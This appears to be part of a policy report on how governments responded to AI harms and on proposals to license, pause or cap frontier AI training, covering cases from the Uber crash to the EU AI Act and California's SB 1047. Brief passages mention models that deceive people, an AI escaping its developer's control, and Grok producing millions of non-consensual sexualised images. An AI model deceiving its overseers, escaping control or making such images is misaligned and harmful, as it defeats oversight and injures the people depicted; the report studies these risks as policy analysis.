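| Strike on a school in Minab, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 | No new limit by early December 2026 | None after 9 months | The laws of war, and a Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Nothing new |

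### Regulators that could act at once

In Tempe, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The human operator in the driver's seat was not watching the road. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests eight days later. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, although Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves.

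The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, wanted something close to a licence for testing automated vehicles. ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB called for a federal review before any test vehicle uses public roads. The NTSB also recommended that states require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing risk and inattentive operators, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). In June 2021 the federal road-safety agency ordered companies only to report crashes.

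California already required permits for robotaxis when one of Cruise's injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. KQED reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had not disclosed the full details of the incident. The department needed no new law. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that its regulations let it suspend a permit immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to public safety. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued carrying passengers.

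The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, moved just as fast in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the FCC had been studying AI in robocalls since November 2023. Twenty-six state attorneys general had already sent comments. About a week after the calls, the FCC's chair proposed a ruling that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, and the commissioners adopted it unanimously.

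The FCC's ruling on AI voices in robocalls is narrower than the ban the agency announced. A law firm's alert, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), points out that callers may still use such voices if they follow the rules for recorded messages, chiefly by getting consent. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under a law against faking caller ID.

The Dutch authorities could also use an existing law, but they took far longer to act. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it often demanded back everything they had received. From 2013 a self-learning model scored claims for risk, based partly on whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the data protection authority announced a fine of €2.75 million for the discriminatory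 use of nationality, and a year later the government opened a public register of its algorithms. The model was only part of the cause, since it selected families for checks while officials applied the harsh repayment rules. Much of the delay was probably because outsiders could not see the scoring and the offender was the state itself.

### Legislatures with a bill under way

Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school used AI to make fake nude images of her and posted them on social media. The Hill's *Bipartisan group of senators targets deepfake revenge porn with new legislation* reports that it took months, dozens of requests and a call from Senator Ted Cruz before the images came down. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry appeared at the launch. Senator Cory Booker delayed the bill. It then passed the Senate, but the House did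 not vote on it before that Congress ended. The next House passed it 409 to 2.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes the act's two parts. The first makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, the second part has required websites that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Some groups object that platforms will take down lawful pictures and that the person who posted them has no right of appeal.

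Chow (2025) called the Take It Down Act the first major law against harm caused by AI, but much of it extends older policy to AI. By then nearly every state had a law on intimate images shared without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an image or threaten to, so it does not apply to people who make images in private or companies that supply the software. In September 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported a 15-year sentence for a man who had targeted numerous victims with real and AI-made images and threats of violence. The act's own maximum is shorter, so the sentence must reflect many counts or other crimes.

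California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a similar history. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued that October. State senators introduced SB 243 in January 2025. The Decoder links the law to several teenage suicides, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. But Raine died in April 2025, more than two months after the bill was introduced, so his death cannot have inspired it. His parents' lawsuit became public in late August, about two weeks before the legislature's final vote, and may have increased support for the bill.

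Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referring users to a crisis line. Operators must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and people harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, also required regular independent audits, but legislators dropped them. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill prompted by the same deaths. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might amount to a ban for minors.

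### The Grok scandal and the EU ban

In late December 2025 the social network X added an image-editing feature from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could post a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to remove the clothes. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) dates the resulting surge of images from 29 December to 9 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A more conservative count by The New York Times (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Several countries blocked Grok, and Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

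The EU already had a bill in progress, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, mainly to loosen the AI Act by simplifying and postponing parts of it. In March 2026, member states added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). The European Parliament also wanted a ban, and the two sides reached agreement on 7 May. British ministers had already announced plans to outlaw nudification apps shortly before the scandal.

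The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it intended the system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

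This rule comes closer to regulating training than any other in the table. Regulators may consider how a company trained its system, and the recitals list cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse among the possible safeguards. But the recitals also state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate such images. A company may therefore train any model, provided it does not supply the model to others or put it into service without adequate safeguards.

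Legislators took about six months to ban the practice behind the Grok scandal. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Those duties cover systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so they would apply to a system like the Dutch one.

Whether the EU needed a new ban is disputed. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigned for it, argued that existing law mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of services built into its platform. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The EU passed the ban before the Commission had finished investigating X under the Act, and that investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026. Enforcement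 of the ban may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament think Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for it.

### Minab, where nothing followed

The deadliest incident in the table has not led to any new limit. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were selecting targets with Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive has said that a human makes the final decision and that he does not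 know what part, if any, Claude played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves, but largely not software that suggests targets to an officer. A legislator who wanted a rule after Minab would have to choose whether to require more recent intelligence, slower approval of strikes or less use of AI, without knowing which would have saved the children.

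### What explains the pattern

Whether a government already had the legal power to act best explains how quickly it responded. Using existing powers, Arizona, California and the FCC took 8 to 22 days, while legislatures needed 6 to 19 months even with a bill in progress. The legislative figures are uncertain because deepfakes and chatbot deaths built up over time, unlike the sudden focusing events that Birkland studies, and so have no clear starting date. The Take It Down Act took more than seven years if counted from 2017, when sexual deepfakes first spread online.

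Having the power to act was not enough in the Dutch case, and it has not been enough in the EU's investigation of X. The kind of power also seems to matter. Cruise needed a permit to operate, and California could withdraw it on its own judgment of the risk. The European Commission has to establish that X broke the law, and X can keep operating while it contests the case. If a government already had a licensing system for frontier models, an incident might bring a suspension within weeks. Nothing in these cases suggests that an incident would lead a government to create such a system. The NTSB asked for one after the Tempe crash, but the federal government chose to require crash reports instead.

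Visible victims matter less than one might expect. The FCC responded to the Biden calls in 18 days, although the calls physically hurt nobody. The children killed in Minab were as visible as any victims in the table. Victims appear to help most when they can campaign for a specific bill, as Berry did, and when nobody seriously disputes what happened to them.

A clear fix may also help, though this is hard to judge because a remedy tends to look obvious once a legislature has adopted it. Companies can ask for consent, delete a picture or display a crisis line without changing their business much. That made these measures easy to write into law, whether or not they work. California adopted its suicide procedure without evidence that a referral from a chatbot prevents deaths.

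Industry resistance seems to affect how strict a rule is more than whether one passes. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X all supported the Take It Down Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. The act mainly punishes users and requires platforms to delete offending content. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for such apps but, in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Technology companies also heavily opposed California's stricter chatbot bill. The EU ban is a partial exception, since it places duties on the makers of AI systems, but it came in a package that gave the industry more time to comply with other rules.

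A simpler reason why none of these rules restricts training is that most of the harms did not depend on a large training run. The magician who cloned Biden's voice said that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar, and the Dutch risk model was tiny compared with a language model. A cap at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would have prevented neither. The suicides and the Grok images are better evidence, because OpenAI and xAI do train frontier models. Legislators in California and the EU could have tried to limit what such companies build, but they regulated how the products behave instead. Even in these cases, a smaller model could have done the same damage, so a limit on training would have been a poor remedy. The EU's duties for large general-purpose models, which do depend on training compute, arose separately from these incidents.

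Eight cases cannot establish a general rule. None of them led to limits on training, but even if they were independent and drawn at random from all serious AI incidents, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with as many as 31 percent of such incidents leading to limits, because 0.69^8 is about 0.05. The cases are neither independent nor random. Two are car crashes, two concern fake nude images, and all are well known, mostly because a government responded. They also all involve harm to particular people from a system in ordinary use. A legislature might react quite differently if a model shut down a power grid or escaped its developer's control, since the size of the training run could then plausibly be part of the cause.

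## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the first licensing proposals, 2022–2023

The first wide public debate about restricting AI training followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about two months, an estimated 100 million people were using it. The launch injured nobody, so it falls outside Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it had a similar effect on attention. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said the Senate could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

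### From the launch to the extinction statement

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the halt should be verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

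The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. But the letter gave no compute figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so another laboratory could not have been sure which of its own training runs the pause covered.

On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way to opt out, and restored access on 28 April. Like the California officials who suspended Cruise's permits, the Italian authority could act fast because it already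 had the power to do so. Its complaint was partly about training, but the remedy did not limit the size or capability of the models OpenAI trained.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three had signed the pause letter. The new statement was easier to sign because it did not commit anyone to a particular policy.

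### Three designs for a licence

By then Altman had proposed his own policy, telling a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out a more detailed version. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Senator Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for a bill.

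| Proposal | What would need a licence | Who would decide | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developing and releasing models above a set level of capability | A new federal agency, which could also withdraw the licence | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide release of a frontier model, and possibly its development | A regulator, new or existing | For release, compliance with safety standards; for development, security and risk management |
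| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | An independent oversight body | The developer's risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting, checked by audits |

Altman's plan would have exempted the models of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said that basing it on compute would be easiest, but that he would prefer to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability threshold is hard to apply to a training licence because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

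Anderljung and colleagues avoided the difficulty by setting different conditions for development and release. Their release licence would resemble drug approval. They doubted that this licence would be enough, because thieves might steal a model before its release, and because developers use models internally and test them on outside workers well before launch. A company might also never release a model and sell the inventions it produced. A development licence would depend on conditions a regulator can check before a run, such as protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment. The paper's precedents are American rules that require a special certificate to test experimental aircraft and registration to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

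The paper sorts models into four grades of risk to guide decisions about release. A model that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with strong safeguards. A model that could design a pathogen capable of causing a Covid-scale pandemic and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

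The paper also contains an early version of pacing. Safety standards could forbid large jumps in capability, measured as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe and adjusted for better algorithms. For example, suppose the largest such model used 10^25 FLOP, the permitted multiple was four, and algorithms had since become twice as efficient. The next run could then use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would achieve as much as 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have with the older algorithms.

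The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is much shorter but broader in one respect. The text on the U.S. Senate's website includes facial recognition, so some quite small models would need licences. It is unclear whether developers would need a licence before training or only before release. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, which supported the plan, read it as covering development. Georgetown University's technology policy centre, CSET, pointed out that Congress would have to define some basic terms before anyone could license AI firms.

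Two other witnesses at Altman's hearing offered alternatives. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company offered a product to about 100 million people, a threshold based on users rather than training compute.

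### The purpose of a pause

Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported the six-month halt. Altman replied that developers should have to meet safety standards and pass audits, and that a "calendar clock pause" was the wrong approach. He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months after the first six ended. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, so by his account the halt would have had little effect on the company. Google had announced six days earlier that it was training its Gemini model.

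The letter called for laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, while governments set up AI regulators and began tracking large computing clusters. It did not explain what should happen if the protocols were not ready by the end of the pause. During the recombinant DNA pause, biologists needed seven months just to agree on precautions among themselves, with far less money at stake.

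Some signatories did not expect a halt. Marcus told the senators that he had signed to draw attention to the problem, and that he would rather pause the mass release of new systems than pause research on them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he now thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger with an extra year or two.

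This is a good argument about alignment research, but it does not apply to the rest of the letter's plan. A government can set up an inspectorate, or find out who owns the large clusters, without a dangerous model to study. In June 2026, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. It is unclear whether governments would have used a pause in 2023 to get ahead of it.

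In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called a pause "just not possible", given rival states and the trillions of dollars invested in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he still considered even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he was proposing a plan for one. Lotz (2026) covers his November follow-up in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei attributes his change of mind mainly to the Hugging Face breach and to faster progress, as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

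Not everyone accepts that the facts have changed so much. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) compared this to the earlier calls for a pause. The group disputes the underlying claim that recursive self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

### Immature tests and open models

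A licensing agency in 2023 would have had few reliable tests to use. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no comprehensive set of tests existed and warned that hasty rules could lock in poor methods. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where weaker rules seemed inadequate. Requiring them for the AI systems of the time might have been excessive.

Amodei recalls that Anthropic supported transparency laws first for much the same reason. The company had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95 percent of its compliance work to things that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite such a policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a law. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to require outside testing of models above a compute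 threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal the government could block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

The objection that tests of AI models are weak applies more strongly to release licences than to the development licence in the 2023 paper. An inspector can check whether a laboratory protects its models from theft without knowing how to measure the models' ability to deceive. But such a development licence would mostly regulate how carefully a company trained a model, and would seldom stop the company from training it.

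Developers of open models also objected that a cautious agency would have most reason to refuse them a licence, because a company can withdraw a chatbot but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues did suggest that developers hold back weights until a model appears sufficiently safe. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that the law should regulate uses instead.

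Altman replied that open projects and start-ups below the licensing threshold should be exempt. But a threshold set just above GPT-4's training compute would have covered an open model within 16 months of GPT-4's release. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which by outside estimates took almost twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

### Licensing and incumbents

The most persistent objection to licensing is that it would serve the companies already in the lead. The licensing agency could come to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture, and large firms can afford to comply with rules that keep smaller rivals out.

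At Altman's hearing, Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus warned of rules that would burden small firms and achieve little else. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, thought the main weakness was a lack of expertise, because company scientists would "run circles around" an agency without its own. Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies already had too much power.

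Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He also saw some benefit in having few frontier developers, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. That is a reasonable point about safety, but in making it he conceded much of the critics' case. Marcus replied to Hawley that lawsuits can take a decade or more. By September Hawley had backed a licensing plan that kept the right to sue and added strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help small developers comply.

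How much a licence favours incumbents depends largely on what it costs a newcomer. Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP at $7 million. If an application cost $1 million, it would add about 14 percent to that cost, but only 1.4 percent at 10^26 FLOP. A cap, by contrast, stops the leaders first and lets others catch up, as the pause letter would have done with OpenAI. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a competitor, xAI, on 9 March 2023.

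Altman's later conduct is ambiguous evidence about his motives. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025). If he had wanted licensing mainly to shut out rivals, he had reason to keep asking for it as more of them appeared. But he may have decided that licensing would restrict OpenAI more than he had expected, or adapted to lawmakers who now cared more about competing with China.

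In 2026 the argument extended from licences to slowing AI development. According to a hostile editorial, the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google joined Amodei's September call to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is what a critic of incumbents would fear. His answer is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, and his June proposal would let the government authorise private testing bodies under rules against political favouritism. These measures could expose a company that breaks its promises, but they would do little for a newcomer trying to catch up.

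### Why neither passed, and what remained

No government agency had the power to order the pause, and no company wanted to stop alone. Booker told the hearing that "nobody's pausing" and that there was no body to enforce a halt. Blumenthal added that foreign adversaries would continue anyway.

Licensing had better prospects. The law firm Pillsbury lists senators of both parties who supported a new AI agency, and Anderljung and colleagues cite an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of Americans favoured government approval of some AI systems before release. Yet Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Kingdon's theory suggests this was partly because nobody had a finished bill. Senator Kefauver's drug bill was already in Congress when the thalidomide scandal broke. In 2023 attention came before the framework, which was released just over nine months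 after ChatGPT. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but Congress never enacted the framework.

Congress had no disaster to respond to, and the advocates of licensing gave it another reason to wait. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the 2023 paper both proposed licences only for systems more dangerous than those then in use.

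Weaker versions of the proposals survived. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. President Biden's executive order that October used a compute threshold, but only to require reports. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November. Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test models, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes began to develop the kind of tests that a licensing agency would have lacked in 2023.

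The Future of Life Institute moved in the other direction, and its 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. The new conditions specify when a halt would end, which Altman had asked about, but the halt could last indefinitely if they are never met.

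## Compute thresholds become law, 2023–2026

Seven weeks after the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the United States adopted its first rule with a compute threshold, and other governments followed. These rules require developers above the threshold to report their work, publish a safety plan, test their models or hire an auditor, but none requires a licence to start a training run.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can an official stop a training run? |
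|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results | $10,000 or a year in prison, under an older law | No |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission can take a model off the market |
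| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | No, though a court could have issued an order |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
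| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but large developers must register |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but large developers must register |
| China's rules on generative AI, from August 2023 | None; they cover services open to the public | Security assessment and filing before launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | No, but officials can hold up the launch |
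| Britain | None | None in law; companies volunteer for testing | None | No |

### Biden's reporting order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its reporting section (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company developing a model that used more than 10^26 operations in training had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

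The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and capacity. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and at 40 percent of its top speed it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Officials would therefore have known where the largest runs could take place, even if a developer failed to report one. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

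In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them, but it never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). It had lasted less than 15 months. The first model known to have passed its main threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, although the duty to report planned training had probably applied to some of the models that later passed it.

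A second Biden rule, published by the Commerce Department in January 2025, used the same threshold. It would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. It would have restricted exports of trained models but not training within the United States.

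### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models in the table. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the European market or society as a whole. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. This addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds, because the Commission does not have to wait for a new law.

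A developer can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the same Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor would be responsible for Composer 2.5 under that test, since its own training reportedly made up 85 percent of the total compute.

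The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will do so. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to a recital under which developers are expected to know this before a model is finished. The Commission may therefore hear about a run before it ends, or even before it starts, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole act with the latest changes marked. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds serious grounds for concern, it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn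 or recalled. A company can release a model without first obtaining a licence, and the Commission has to make the case for withdrawing it.

That power is weakest over models that never reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before companies offer them in the EU. A recital also exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model, if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Recursive self-improvement would begin with a laboratory using an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, and a laboratory that used the model only for this could probably rely on these exclusions, at least until it planned a release.

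It is too early to tell how the Commission will use its power to fine companies under these provisions. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

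The number of models covered has grown quickly. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said the models with systemic risk came from "a handful of companies". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models above the threshold, though some may not be on sale in Europe.

The Digital Omnibus loosened parts of the act but not the compute threshold, and the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still classifies models with systemic risk as before. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) ranks a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, among the eight most important changes. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on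 AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, built both the system and the model it runs on. One office, instead of 27 sets of national authorities, is therefore mainly responsible for a product such as ChatGPT.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California came closer than the EU to setting conditions on training itself. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Its central requirement, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, was that developers have a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely "before beginning to initially train a covered model". They could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable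 risk that it would cause or enable a disaster, such as an attack with many deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Companies renting out large clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would have let a developer with a safety plan and a shutdown switch begin training without anyone's approval, so it was not a licensing law. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction. An early version would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*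 reports that legislators replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker powers to enforce it before any harm had occurred, got much of what it wanted, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was to the threshold. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about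 what AI systems can do, and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

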